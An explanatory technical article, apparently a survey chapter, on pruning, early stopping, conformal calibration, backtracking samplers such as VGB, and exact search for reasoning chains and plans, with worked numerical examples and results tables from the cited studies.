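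The three older signals beat random selection in only 4 of 14 comparisons. STOP beat it in all five of its comparisons and had the highest accuracy of the four signals with each of the three smaller models. A competition with 30 problems and eight chains per problem gives only 240 results, so a single gain of two or three points could be chance, but the consistency across 20 comparisons is harder to explain by chance.

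The token saving comes from finishing fewer chains and depends little on the quality of the signal. On AIME 2025, a complete chain averages about 10,500 tokens. Writing 64 beginnings and finishing any eight of them takes about 199,000 tokens instead of 673,000, a saving of 70%, compared with 72% for STOP. A good signal improves the accuracy of the chains that remain.

A higher average doesn't guarantee a better vote either, because the vote is over eight answers instead of 64. With equal compute, and the saved tokens used to generate more beginnings, STOP raised GPT-OSS-20B's accuracy on AIME 2025 from 84% to nearly 90%, or about two more problems solved.

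Part of STOP's advantage over the PRM comes from its training labels. When Bi and colleagues retrained the PRM on the same labels, its result for the smallest model on AIME 2024 rose from 32.5% to 37.5%, close to STOP's 37.9%. With GPT-OSS-20B on AIME 2025, however, the retrained PRM reached only 69.6%, compared with 75.4% for STOP, so access to the model's internal state seems to help as well. STOP also takes 0.2 seconds per check, compared with 1.1 for the PRM, because it doesn't reread the text.

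The large gain on GPQA may be partly due to the training data, which included other questions from the same collection. On logic puzzles, which were not in the training data, STOP raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average accuracy from 73.7% to 77.2%.

Bi and colleagues also fitted a formula for how many chains to keep. For problems that take about 8,650 tokens, it gives about one chain in ten after the first 2,048 tokens. For problems that take about 12,000 tokens, it gives about three in ten, even though the program uses the first 3,000 tokens and has a larger budget. They fitted the formula with one model on two sets of problems, so its dependence on problem length is estimated from only two lengths.

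### When another paragraph is worth its cost

With a single chain, the program has to decide when to stop thinking and answer. A common method trains a classifier to estimate whether the current answer would be correct and stops once the estimate passes a fixed threshold. Ehab, El Gadarri and colleagues (2026), in *OS-Pruner*, argue that the decision should also depend on what further reasoning would bring. They give each stopping point the reward

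A − λL,

where A is the accuracy of the answer at that point, L is the number of tokens so far and λ is the price of a token. The best rule stops when the chance of being correct now is at least as high as the expected value of continuing, after subtracting the price of the extra tokens.

Suppose λ = 0.0001, so 100 extra tokens must raise the chance of a correct answer by one percentage point to be worthwhile. Two equally common kinds of chain each have a 10% chance of being correct if they stop now. The first kind is certain to reach the right answer after 100 more tokens, so continuing is worth 1 − 0.01 = 0.99. The second kind would run for another 10,000 tokens and fail, so continuing is worth −1. The best rule continues the first and stops the second, for an average value of 0.545. A threshold on the current chance of success has to treat both alike, so it averages 0.1 if it stops them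 and −0.005 if it continues them. Ehab and colleagues prove that the best rule can beat every fixed threshold by any factor, even if the threshold uses exact probabilities. The proof doesn't show that a trained rule can tell the two kinds of chain apart.

They trained such a rule on about 40,000 mathematics problems by interrupting each chain after every paragraph, forcing the model to answer immediately, and comparing the answer with the key. At the end of each paragraph, the trained rule outputs a probability of stopping. The arrows in the table show the change from full chains to stopped ones. DRPO-7B is a version of the DeepSeek model that its developers had already trained to be brief.

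| Model | GSM8K accuracy | GSM8K tokens | MATH-500 accuracy | MATH-500 tokens | AIME accuracy | AIME tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-7B | 88.7% → 88.0% | 1,219 → 496 | 77.4% → 78.1% | 3,377 → 1,325 | 48.0% → 47.1% | 9,873 → 9,190 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 93.4% → 92.7% | 278 → 223 | 92.3% → 89.4% | 1,126 → 728 | 67.5% → 66.0% | 6,001 → 5,617 |
| DRPO-7B | 91.5% → 91.0% | 398 → 322 | 85.6% → 85.7% | 1,096 → 807 | 44.4% → 36.9% | 4,359 → 2,006 |

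The savings are largest on easy and medium problems with the DeepSeek model, which often keeps writing after it has the answer. On the hard AIME problems, the rule either stopped late and saved little or, with DRPO-7B, halved the text but lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. Ehab and colleagues choose each setting by a formula that weighs accuracy against length. By that formula, the DRPO-7B result on AIME should have a clearly negative score, but the paper lists a positive one. The MATH-500 figures for DeepSeek-7B also differ between the paper's text and its table, so the exact savings are uncertain.

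Two features of the set-up limit how far the results generalize. The training data left out every chain longer than 15,000 tokens, so the rule had no examples of the chains most worth abandoning. The program also forced the models to give only a final answer after the cut. When Ehab and colleagues let them write freely, the two seven-billion-parameter models often resumed reasoning in the answer section.

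### Deleting steps from a finished chain

"Pruning a chain of thought" can also mean removing steps from a chain the model has already completed, to produce shorter training examples. This doesn't reduce the text the model generates for that chain or choose between candidates.

*Graph-Based Chain-of-Thought Pruning for Reducing Redundant Reflections in Reasoning LLMs* (Yuan, He and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to turn each chain into a graph of which steps depend on which, and to label each step as progress or review (checking or restating earlier work). A program then deletes a review step if fewer than two later steps depend on it, directly or indirectly, or if it comes in the last tenth of the graph's depth. This shortened the average chain from 6,468 tokens to 4,439.

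To test whether the deleted steps mattered, they took 1,000 examples, gave a seven-billion-parameter model the question together with one version of the chain, and had it answer eight times:

| Chain given to the model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Full chain | 98.95% |
| After deleting review steps | 93.70% |
| Cut to the same length without regard to content | 73.60% |

Choosing what to delete is therefore much better than cutting text indiscriminately, but performance still drops by about five percentage points. Some steps labelled as review evidently contained something the model needed. A planner can check a shortened plan exactly, but a shortened reasoning chain can't be checked that way because a language model guessed the dependencies in its graph.

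After further training that began with the shortened chains, the seven-billion-parameter model used 43% fewer tokens on five sets of mathematics problems, and its average accuracy rose from 59.7% to 61.0%. Yuan and colleagues also used reinforcement learning that rewarded correct answers and penalised length, so these gains can't be attributed to the deletions alone.

### A threshold with a stated error rate

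None of these methods states how often it will discard a correct chain. Conformal calibration can provide such a rate for any score. It uses N cases with known outcomes and a tolerated loss rate α. Engineers sort the N scores from lowest to highest and set the threshold at the score in position

k = ⌊α(N + 1)⌋,

where the brackets mean rounding down.

Suppose engineers have 19 problems with known answers. For each one, the model writes 64 beginnings and then completes them all, and at least one reaches the correct answer. The engineers record the highest score among the beginnings that succeeded. The three lowest of these 19 scores are 0.12, 0.31 and 0.35. If the engineers accept a loss rate of 10%, then k = 0.1 × 20 = 2, and the threshold is the second-lowest score, 0.31. On a new problem, the program discards every beginning that scores below 0.31.

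To see why the rate holds, add the new problem's own highest successful score to the list, which makes 20. If the new problem comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 20 positions. The program loses every successful beginning only if that score is the lowest or second-lowest of the 20, which has a probability of 2/20, or 10%. (This assumes no ties, and that at least one of the new beginnings would succeed.)

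The guarantee holds even if the score is poor. If each problem had a single successful beginning and the scores were random numbers, the threshold would still keep that beginning 90% of the time. But it would also keep about 90% of the wrong beginnings, so the program would save very little. With a better score, the program can prune more of the wrong beginnings, but the guarantee stays at 90%.

The 10% is an average over possible calibration sets as well as new problems. An unlucky set of 19 calibration problems can produce a threshold that is too high, and there is about an 8% chance that the true loss rate exceeds 20%. With 999, the true loss rate would almost always lie between 8% and 12%.

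STOP keeps a fixed number of chains instead of using a threshold, but engineers could calibrate that number in the same way. For each calibration problem, they would record the highest rank of any successful beginning, then keep enough chains to include that rank in the required share of problems.

### Calibrating a search with many steps

*Conformal Autoregressive Generation* applied this calibration to beam search. One of its two methods selects a subset of the finished beam. In a test on predicting the products of chemical reactions, a beam of five contained the correct product in 64.1% of cases. The subset selected at a 95% level contained it in 60.8% of cases, just above the guaranteed 60.2%.

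The other method replaces the fixed width with a calibrated threshold at each step. After the first step, the program discards the calibration cases whose correct sequence scored lowest, at a rate of α, and sets the threshold at the last score discarded. It repeats this with the remaining cases for the second step, and so on. In use, the search keeps every partial sequence that passes the current threshold, however many there are. A correct sequence has to pass all L thresholds, so the guaranteed coverage is

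(1 − α)^L.

The paper tested this on addition, where answers have up to 5 tokens, and on chemical reactions, where they have up to 50:

| Task | Level per step | Guaranteed coverage | Measured coverage | Average number of sequences kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Addition | 99% | 95.1% | 96.1% | 10.4 |
| Addition | 98% | 90.4% | 92.4% | 4.8 |
| Addition | 95% | 77.4% | 82.3% | 1.8 |
| Reactions | 99.5% | 77.8% | 80.6% | 47 |
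| Reactions | 99% | 60.5% | 69.3% | 4.1 |

Measured coverage exceeds the guarantee partly because many answers end before the maximum length. At a level of 99%, the reaction search kept about four sequences on average and covered about as many correct products as a fixed beam of ten. Increasing the level to 99.5% raised coverage by 11 points but kept more than ten times as many sequences.

Over 50 steps, 95% coverage per step guarantees only 8% coverage overall. To guarantee 90% overall, α has to be about 0.2% per step, which requires at least 475 calibration cases. With fewer cases, k rounds down to zero and the rule can't discard anything. Each step is a single token, and the reasoning chains in Bi and colleagues' tests often had around 10,000 tokens.

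*COVER* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) aims for a coverage of 1 − α over the whole sequence. It chooses all the thresholds together so that at least a fraction 1 − α of the calibration sequences pass every threshold. It also sets separate thresholds for groups of tokens with similar scores, because a single threshold tends to remove correct sequences that contain rare tokens.

Chen and colleagues bound the failure rate by α plus error terms summed over all steps and groups, so the bound depends on the number of steps, even though they describe the resulting coverage as independent of length. The error terms vanish only as the calibration set grows. With 50 steps, one group per step, 1,000 calibration cases and about 95% confidence, one of these terms adds 0.024 per step, or 1.2 in total. A failure rate cannot exceed 1, so the bound is uninformative in this case. With 100,000 cases, the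 same term adds only 0.012 in total. The paper's main text reports no experiments, so it is unclear how well the method works in practice.

If the scores at different steps are comparable, a simpler method also avoids the exponential loss. Engineers can record the lowest score each calibration chain receives at any step and apply the ordinary rule to these minimums, taking the highest one among the successful chains for each problem. On a new problem, at least one successful chain survives every cut exactly when this maximum is above the threshold. The total loss rate is therefore α for any number of steps. However, the threshold is lower because even good chains sometimes score low, so the program discards fewer bad chains. The running minimum in Fu and colleagues' method would suit this calibration, though their own threshold uses no labels.

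### Error rates for stopping a single chain

Ending a single chain early carries a different risk, because the program may return a wrong answer. *Conformal Thinking* (2026) lets the user set the tolerated rate of such errors and uses calibration problems to choose the stopping threshold. The method has an upper threshold for stopping chains that have probably reached the right answer, and it also stops when the model is unlikely to solve the problem within its budget.

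*When Does Learning to Stop Help?* (2026) distinguishes two kinds of guarantee. Conformal risk control limits the expected error rate. Learn-then-Test limits the rate itself with a stated confidence, such as 95%, to allow for an unlucky calibration set. The paper also counts the tokens spent on provisional answers while deciding whether to stop, because these tokens reduce the saving.

The more often a program checks whether to stop a chain, the more likely it is to stop too soon. If each of 20 independent checks has a 5% chance of a false alarm, there is a 64% chance of at least one. *Calibration-Free Early Stopping for Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via E-processes* (2026) limits this risk with a running measure of evidence that starts at 1 and grows when the signal contradicts a hypothesis. If the hypothesis is true, the measure is not expected to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches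 1/α is at most α. With α = 5%, the program can check after every step and stop when the measure reaches 20, while keeping the overall chance of a false alarm to at most 5%.

This method needs no calibration problems, which helps because engineers rarely have a separate set for every model, problem type and prompt format. But the paper describes its guarantee as applying to the signal, so the limit on false alarms doesn't protect against a wrong answer when the signal looks settled.

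### Successive elimination

Another way to prune with a stated error rate is to test the options repeatedly. In a bandit problem, a decision-maker tries several options whose average results are unknown. Successive elimination tries every remaining option once per round and calculates a confidence interval for each average. It drops an option only when every value in its interval is worse than every value in another option's interval.

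If all K options have results within a range of width R, a standard interval after n rounds is the observed average plus or minus

r = R √( ln(2Kn(n + 1)/δ) / (2n) ).

With probability at least 1 − δ, every interval contains its option's true average in every round. When this holds, the rule never drops the best option, because that option's interval always overlaps the others or lies on the better side of them. The rule drops an option only when its observed average is worse than another's by more than 2r. This margin corresponds to the 2e in dominance pruning, but r shrinks with every round, while e was a fixed limit on the proxy's error.

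Suppose the courier firm doesn't know how long its five routes take and drives each one once a day. Times vary by up to 5 minutes either way, so R = 10, and the firm sets δ at 5%. If the observed averages match the true times, the rule drops A and E, which take 22 minutes each, after 24 days, and C, which takes 20, after 40 days. D takes only 3 minutes longer than B, so the rule keeps both until day 383. Beam search would have dropped whichever of the two was slower on the first day.

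Now suppose the firm records only minutes, as in its old delivery data. The averages are 10 for A, 12 for B and C, 15 for D and 18 for E. With the same daily variation, the rule drops D after 119 days, and B and C after 951. This removes both satisfactory routes and keeps A. The 95% confidence is justified, because A really is the fastest route, but minutes are the wrong quantity to measure, and more data would only increase the confidence that A is fastest.

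Successive elimination usually takes too much computation for reasoning chains, because each trial means completing a partial chain and checking the answer. In a group of eight, distinguishing a partial chain that succeeds 60% of the time from one that succeeds 20% of the time takes about 206 continuations of each. If an exact check is available, the program could instead return the first correct answer. The method makes more sense for choices that an operator will use many times, such as which of several prompts to give the model.

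### Matching cases and true labels

Successive elimination needs repeated trials of the same options under stable conditions. Conformal calibration needs no repeated trials, but like the stopping rule for the 15-puzzle, it requires calibration cases from the same source as the new ones. Even a change in the mix of problems can violate this requirement. Suppose a threshold loses every correct chain on 5% of easy problems and 55% of hard ones. If 90% of the calibration problems are easy, the overall loss rate is 10%, as intended. If users then send as many hard problems as easy ones, the rate rises to 30%.

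Even when the calibration data match the new cases, the stated error rate is an average over all cases. In the addition test in *Conformal Autoregressive Generation*, overall coverage met the guarantee, but coverage varied considerably with answer length. Engineers can calibrate separately for each group if they can identify the groups and have enough cases in each.

The labels determine what the error rate refers to. Ehab and colleagues compare their method with a classifier that predicts whether the current answer will stay the same until the end of the chain. A calibrated version could guarantee 95% agreement with the full chain. But DeepSeek-7B's full chains are right on only 48% of AIME problems, so the stopped chains could be right on anywhere from 43% to 53%. For this reason, *When Does Learning to Stop Help?* trains its stopping rule on a label that matches the error it certifies.

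Many tasks have no answer key, so engineers may use a learned judge to supply the labels. In the example with 19 problems, the threshold would then have a 90% chance of keeping a chain that the judge calls correct. If that chain is actually wrong on 15% of problems, the chance of keeping a truly correct one may be as low as 75%. The engineers need true labels for a sample of problems to estimate that 15%, and they could have used those labels to calibrate the threshold directly.

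## Random selection and backtracking instead of permanent removal

Calibration can limit how often a search discards every correct chain, but the search can't recover from that mistake if removal is permanent. Engineers can reduce the harm from pruning mistakes, for example by restarting without the pruning rule, choosing which chains to keep partly at random, or letting the search backtrack. These methods help when the scores used for pruning are inaccurate, but they don't correct errors in how the final answer is judged.

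### Restarting without the pruning rule

In every state, the planner FF solves a simplified version of the problem in which no action undoes anything, and records what the first round of actions in the solution is meant to achieve. An action is "helpful" if it is possible in that state and achieves at least one of those things. In Gripper, a robot holding two balls in the first room can move to the second room or drop either ball. Only moving is helpful, so the rule reduces three options to one.

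*The FF Planning System* also gives a problem with six actions in which the rule removes every solution. The same thing happens to a courier who needs gates A and B both open when only B is open. The courier can force a gate open immediately, but this shuts the other one. Opening a gate with its key doesn't affect the other, but the courier has to fetch the key first. In the simplified problem, forcing gate A reaches the goal in one action, so FF considers only forcing gates. It opens A, which shuts B, then opens B, which shuts A, and never fetches a key.

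FF starts its second, unrestricted search only when the first search runs out of new states to try. A broader definition of "helpful" would have made the pruning safe from the start, but in the tests every possible action met that definition, so nothing was pruned.

The unsafe rule made the first search significantly faster in 15 of 20 problem families and slower in two. The table shows the average time in seconds for some of the 20 families, without the second search. Unsolved problems count as 150 seconds, the time limit.

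| Problem family | All actions | Helpful actions only |
|---|---|---|
| Fridge | 52.6 | 2.8 |
| Grid | 99.2 | 11.7 |
| Schedule | 141.4 | 13.8 |
| Bulldozer | 15.7 | 141.0 |
| Briefcaseworld | 116.2 | 150.0 |

In Briefcaseworld, the pruned search solved almost none of the tasks, so FF depends on its second search there. But in transport problems where vehicles can run out of fuel, the second search used up the computer's memory on the larger tasks.

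The restart also depends on detecting failure, which FF can do because it can check exactly whether a plan reaches the goal. If the first search finds a valid but needlessly long plan, FF returns it without restarting. Similarly, a system that uses a learned final judge would not restart after a wrong answer that the judge accepts.

### Drawing the survivors at random

Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring chains, even if they all share a mistake that the verifier overrates. Yu and colleagues tried drawing the survivors at random instead, with a preference for high scores. A chain with score vᵢ has the probability

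pᵢ = exp(vᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(vⱼ/T),

a formula known as the softmax. The temperature T determines how much the scores matter. At T = 0.1, a chain that scores 0.9 is 2.7 times as likely to be drawn as one that scores 0.8. At T = 10, even a score of 1 gives only a 10.5% higher probability than a score of 0, so the draw is almost uniform.

They tested this by selecting eight chains from 64, using DeepSeekMath and the outcome value model. The table shows the change in the share of selections that kept at least one valid chain, in percentage points compared with keeping the top eight.

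| Problems | T = 0.1 | T = 1 | T = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +1.6 | +2.0 | +1.6 |
| MATH | +2.8 | +5.4 | +6.1 |
| MATH Level 4, left out of training | +8.7 | +11.8 | +11.2 |
| MATH Level 5, left out of training | +5.3 | +10.3 | +11.2 |

At T = 1, random selection produced larger gains in all four settings than having the model finish each chain once before scoring it, and it required no extra text. But at T = 10, nearly ignoring the verifier's scores worked better than following them, which suggests the scores were poor. If eight of the 64 chains are valid, a uniform draw of eight keeps at least one valid chain 68% of the time. The eight highest-scoring chains may include none if the verifier makes the same mistake about all the valid ones.

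Better results at single steps don't imply a better search, and Yu and colleagues report no results for complete searches with random selection. A uniform draw leaves the share of valid chains unchanged on average. If half the continuations of a valid chain go wrong, the share halves at each step, and only about one chain in 64 is still valid after six steps. A useful ranking counteracts this by favouring valid chains. Without one, the search resembles independent sampling, except that many of its chains share a beginning.

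Random selection also doesn't restore chains that the search has dropped. It only gives low-scoring chains a chance of surviving each draw.

### Particle methods

Particle methods also select at random, but they may keep several copies of a promising chain. *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers* (Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues, 2025) cites several such methods, including one by Puri and colleagues (2025) that treats the verifier's score as a noisy likelihood, or uncertain evidence that a chain is on the right track.

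Suppose four partial chains score 0.8, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.4, so their shares of the total are 40%, 20%, 20% and 20%. In a basic version, the program draws four times with these probabilities and can draw the same chain more than once. The first chain gets 1.6 copies on average, and each of the others has a 0.8⁴, or 41%, chance of never being drawn. The model then continues each copy separately. The number of copies now represents the evidence from the scores, much as merged states had to keep their votes.

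Repeated draws reduce variety even if the scores contain no information. With eight chains and equal scores, all eight typically descend from the same beginning after about 15 rounds, so any mistake in that beginning is then in every chain. According to Rohatgi and colleagues, particle methods typically don't backtrack and have no performance guarantee for a limited amount of computation. Whether they can match the guarantees of methods that do backtrack is an open question.

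### How a small error grows with length

To study backtracking, Rohatgi and colleagues set a different goal from finding the best answer. The program should draw each complete answer y with a probability proportional to

π(y) · τ(y),

where π(y) is the probability that the language model writes y, and τ(y) is a reward that is zero or positive. If the reward is 1 for correct answers and 0 for wrong ones, the target is the model's own distribution of correct answers. The value V(s) of a partial answer s is the average reward if the model finishes it, which in this case is its chance of success.

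Given the exact V, the program could build an answer from left to right, choosing each next token with a probability proportional to the model's probability for it times the value of the extended answer. This forward sampling would match the target perfectly. But a learned estimate V̂ usually contains errors, and forward sampling can amplify them.

In the simplest example, the model writes a string of H letters, choosing *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability each time, and the string is acceptable if it contains no *c*. After h letters, a string without a *c* has value (2/3)^(H−h). Suppose the verifier is exact except that it overrates by 10% every string ending in *a*. Forward sampling then chooses *a* with probability 1.1/2.1, or 52.4%, instead of 50%.

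Over 100 letters, this makes the string of all a's about 105 times as likely as it should be. A standard measure of the overall error is the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is about 19% for 100 letters and about 98% for 10,000 letters, even though no score is off by more than 10%. In general, an error of ε per score leads to a distance of order ε√H, up to the maximum of 1.

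In a second example, the verifier returns the correct value one step late. The score after a new letter then doesn't depend on that letter, so forward sampling has no guidance in choosing it. The next score shows whether the choice was good, but the program can use that information only if it can go back and change the letter.

### A walk that can step back

Rohatgi and colleagues' algorithm, VGB, adds this step. It generalises a method that Sinclair and Jerrum developed in 1989 to draw random solutions with the help of approximate counts. The program moves through the tree of partial answers. From a partial answer s, it chooses its next move with these weights:

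- V̂(s) for deleting the last token
- p(x | s) · V̂(sx) for adding token x, where p(x | s) is the model's probability for x after s

At the root, the program can only add a token, and at a complete answer it can only delete one. In the version that Rohatgi and colleagues analyse, the program stays where it is half the time, which ensures the walk settles into a stable distribution.

With exact values, the weights for adding a token sum to V(s), which is also the weight for stepping back. The program is therefore equally likely to go forward and back. In the three-letter example, the 10% error changes the probabilities slightly (leaving out the times when the program stays put):

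| Current string | Step back | Add a | Add b |
|---|---|---|---|
| No error | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Ends in b | 48.8% | 26.8% | 24.4% |
| Ends in a | 51.2% | 25.6% | 23.3% |

The program adds an a too often, but it also steps back from an a too often, so the error partly corrects itself.

For complete answers, the correction can be exact. Let π(s) be the probability that the model's answer begins with s, and give the connection between s and the partial answer before it the weight π(s) · V̂(s). Multiplying all the weights for moves from s by π(s) doesn't change the probabilities, and it turns each of them into the weight of the corresponding connection. The program therefore always picks among the connections at its current position in proportion to their weights. In a walk of this kind, the long-run share of time at any position is proportional to the total weight of its connections. A complete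 answer y has only one connection, so its share is proportional to

π(y) · V̂(y).

If V̂(y) is the exact reward τ(y), this is the target distribution. Errors in the scores of partial answers affect how long the program takes and how often it is at a complete answer, but not the relative frequencies of complete answers.

This argument holds only if the program can reach every acceptable answer. If a partial answer scores exactly 0, its connection has no weight, so the program never enters that branch. A verifier with a hard rule, such as one that rejects every rounded number, can therefore still remove correct answers permanently.

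### The guarantee with exact final rewards

Rohatgi and colleagues' first theorem assumes that the program knows the exact reward of every complete answer, and that every partial answer's score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its true value. The program then needs a number of steps of order

H² · (1 + ε)⁴ · log(1/δ),

leaving out smaller logarithmic factors. After that many steps, it is at a complete answer with a probability of at least 1/(8(1 + ε)H). If it is, the distribution of that answer is within a total variation distance of δ from the target. Otherwise, the program runs again. Since it may need about H runs, the total time is of order H³, although making the program stay longer at complete answers would reduce this to H².

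The verifier's error ε affects only the running time. Even if the scores are off by a factor of 2, the program can get within any chosen distance δ of the target, and each tenfold reduction in δ adds only a fixed number of steps.

Writing whole strings and discarding the unacceptable ones is also exact, but only a fraction (2/3)¹⁰⁰ of all 100-letter strings contain no c. The program would have to write about 4 × 10¹⁷ strings to find one, whereas H³ is one million.

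The theorem suits verifiers trained on sampled continuations, because they estimate the average chance of success, which is what VGB requires. The score of 0.01 that misled a search for any chain that can still succeed is the correct score for VGB.

### The guarantee with learned final rewards

If the reward for complete answers is also learned, the walk settles on π(y) · V̂(y) instead of the target. In the three-letter example, the verifier overrates complete strings that end in a, so the last letter is a in 52.4% of samples. The earlier letters have the right probabilities. The total variation distance is 2.4% for any length, compared with 98% for forward sampling with 10,000 letters. VGB avoids amplifying the error, but running it longer doesn't remove the 2.4%. No algorithm could remove it using only the scores, because the same scores are compatible with different true rewards.

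The second theorem covers this case and also relaxes the limit on errors. The ratio of the learned to the true value, and its inverse, need only average at most 1 + ε at each length, where the average is over answers drawn from the target π\*. The program returns its position at a randomly chosen time during the walk. If π̂(y) is the probability that it returns y, then

Pr( π\*(y)/π̂(y) > 48H(1 + ε)²/δ ) ≤ δ,

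where y is drawn from the target. For H = 100, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.1, the limit is about 58,000. VGB therefore returns typical target answers at no less than 1/58,000 of their proper rate, with exceptions that make up at most 10% of the target. This is weak, but the factor grows only in proportion to H, while forward sampling can neglect such answers by a factor that grows exponentially.

The number of steps is of order H⁵(1 + ε)⁶/δ⁴, or about 2 × 10¹⁴ for these values, ignoring constants and logarithms. Rohatgi and colleagues did not try to make this figure small, and the theorem matters mainly because it rules out exponential growth.

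An exact check can turn this coverage into correct answers. If the program draws enough answers with VGB and returns one that passes the check, it succeeds almost as often as if it drew a single answer from the target. With F as the limit of 58,000, it needs about F · log(10), or 134,000, answers to come within 20 percentage points. (The paper's formula for this number has 1/F in place of F, but its proof requires F.)

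The conditions on the errors are stricter than what normal training provides. Training usually reduces the average squared error on answers that the model itself writes, and Rohatgi and colleagues show that making this error small is not enough. One of their examples works like a lock with a code of 100 binary digits, where the true value of the first h digits, if correct, is 2^(h−100). A verifier that returns 0 for every beginning of up to 50 digits is off by at most 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵. Its training error would be almost zero, but it gives no information about the first 50 digits, so finding them could take about 10¹⁵ guesses.

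### Experiments and cost

In their experiments, Rohatgi and colleagues stopped the walk at the first complete answer it reached. This saves time, but they note that it can bias the results, and the theorems don't cover it. They compared VGB mainly with forward sampling.

On the three-letter task, with trained verifiers and strings of five to ten letters, VGB came closer to the target than the other method, and its advantage grew with string length. Both methods used the exact final reward, so both produced only acceptable strings.

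In a second task, the verifier also detects errors late. The model writes groups of four or five digits, in which the earlier digits determine the last one, and the last digit of each group must be 0. The verifier soon learned to recognise a wrong last digit but took much longer to learn to predict it one digit earlier. Until then, forward sampling has only a 50% chance of getting through each group and starts over when it fails, so ten groups take about 1,000 attempts. VGB instead steps back a few digits. It found acceptable answers faster except with the least trained verifiers, and its advantage again grew with length.

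The other tests used language models:

- **Brackets:** A small model completed strings of brackets from an unfamiliar beginning. None of the block-based sampling methods they tested beat VGB on both accuracy and the number of different correct answers.
- **Python test cases:** With a model of half a billion parameters, VGB matched the target distribution of lengths better than forward sampling, with an error of 70 compared with 92. The standard errors were 8 and 7, so the evidence is moderate. The two methods did about equally well on the types of objects in the test cases and on the share of distinct ones.
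- **Sentences without the letter "e":** Here the verifier only checked whether an "e" had appeared so far. Forward sampling can get stuck after a beginning such as "Thank you for your", where "time", "help" and "patience" are all forbidden, and must continue with a less natural word. VGB can revise the beginning. Another language model judged its sentences more coherent over a wide range of settings.

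The improvements mostly required more computation. A program that is equally likely to go forward and back needs about H² moves to complete an answer of H tokens. For 32 tokens, that is about 1,000 moves, compared with 32 for forward sampling. For a reasoning chain of 10,000 tokens, it would be 100 million. If each move adds or deletes a whole reasoning step, a chain of 30 steps takes about 900 moves. Rohatgi and colleagues also tried a version with momentum, which reduces backtracking by making the program more likely to continue in the same direction. They tested neither version on standard mathematics problems, so the experiments don't show whether VGB would improve on beam search there.

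### Sampling well and finding the best plan

Matching a target distribution is a different aim from finding the best plan. In the three-letter example, forward sampling samples from the wrong distribution, but every string it returns is acceptable, so a user who needs just one gains nothing from VGB.

Sampling can still lead to better plans than pruning by average value. In the earlier example, the partial plan X always leads to a result worth 6, while Y leads to 10 one time in ten and otherwise to 0. A beam of width 1 keeps X and gets 6. If the model proposes X and Y equally often, sampling in proportion to the reward returns the result worth 10 one time in seven, for an average of 6.57. If the program draws ten samples and uses an exact check to pick the best, it finds that result 79% of the time. But if one plan is always worth 10 and another always 6, the beam returns the better plan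 every time, while a single sample returns it only 62.5% of the time.

A sampler can get closer to maximising if the target strongly favours high rewards. Rohatgi and colleagues consider targets with τ(y) = exp(r(y)/β), where r(y) is the quality of the answer y. As β falls, the best answers take up more of the target. But if the estimated value of a partial answer, measured on the same scale as r, is off by 0.1, its score is off by a factor of exp(0.1/β). For β = 0.1, this factor is 2.7, and its fourth power, which enters the running time in the first theorem, is 55. For β = 0.01, the fourth power is about 2 × 10¹⁷. The theorem's guarantee, which allows for errors in the guide, therefore becomes useless as sampling approaches maximisation, unless those errors shrink along with β.

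The five courier routes show the same difference. Suppose the model proposes each route equally often and the exact reward is 1 for a satisfactory route and 0 for any other. VGB then returns B and D equally often, even if partial routes are scored only on minutes. Both routes are satisfactory, but D takes 3 minutes longer than the optimum. If the firm draws ten routes and compares their true costs, it almost certainly gets B.

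Suppose the final reward is also learned and accepts any route of at most 12 minutes. VGB returns A, B and C equally often, so only one answer in three is satisfactory. This is still better than a planner that minimises minutes, which would always return A, an unsatisfactory route. Quantilisers use the same effect. If the firm draws ten routes and keeps the fastest, it gets A 98% of the time and the advantage disappears.

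## When finding the proxy's best plan makes the result worse

For the courier's planner, which minimises minutes, a faulty pruning rule could lead to a better route than a flawless rule would. Flawless pruning has made results worse in the same way in machine translation and some games. Whether extra search helps or hurts depends on how the proxy errs among its highest-scoring plans, because a thorough search always picks one of those plans.

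### Exact search in machine translation

A translation model assigns a probability to each possible next token, and a translation's score is the sum of the log probabilities of its tokens. Translation programs use beam search to look for a high-scoring translation, but before 2019 nobody had measured how often they missed the highest-scoring one.

Stahlberg and Byrne (2019) used an exact search in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*. The logarithm of a probability is negative, so every added token lowers the score. The search can therefore use branch-and-bound, with zero as the estimate of what the remaining tokens will add to the score. An ordinary beam search supplies the first complete translation, so the program can prune heavily from the start.

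They translated 2,169 English sentences into German. BLEU measures the overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Search | BLEU | Sentences where it missed the highest score | Empty translations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy (one partial translation) | 29.3 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam search, width 10 | 30.3 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the translation model gave its highest score to an empty translation, and for sentences of more than 40 tokens it almost always did. Beam search produced usable text only because it failed to find the empty translation. With a better model, the share of sentences for which the empty translation scored highest fell to 25.8%.

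The fault lay in the objective, not in exact search itself. When Stahlberg and Byrne forced exact search to match the length of the human translation on about half of the test set, it scored 37.9, compared with 37.0 for beam search. But a working translation system has no human translation to take the length from. A common remedy is to divide the model's score for each translation by the translation's length. This brought exact search to 36.4, still slightly below ordinary beam search.

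An empty output can have the highest probability even if the model has learned its data perfectly. Yoshida, Goyal and Gimpel (2023), in *MAP's not dead yet*, imagine a scientific paper with 2¹⁰⁰ equally good abstracts, each with a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If one training example in a trillion is instead one of ten equally likely bad texts, each bad text has a probability of 10⁻¹³, so a perfect model must rank all ten above every good abstract. Sampling from the model would almost never produce a bad text, but an exact search for the most probable output would always return one.

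Yoshida and colleagues found the same pattern in LLaMA-7B, a general language model, whose most probable answer was empty for 70.7% of 1,000 prompts. For two versions trained further on complete answers, the rates were 16% and 7.7%. When they fixed the length in advance for a translation model and a story model, the most probable text of that length was nearly always fluent, although they could test only lengths up to 12 tokens.

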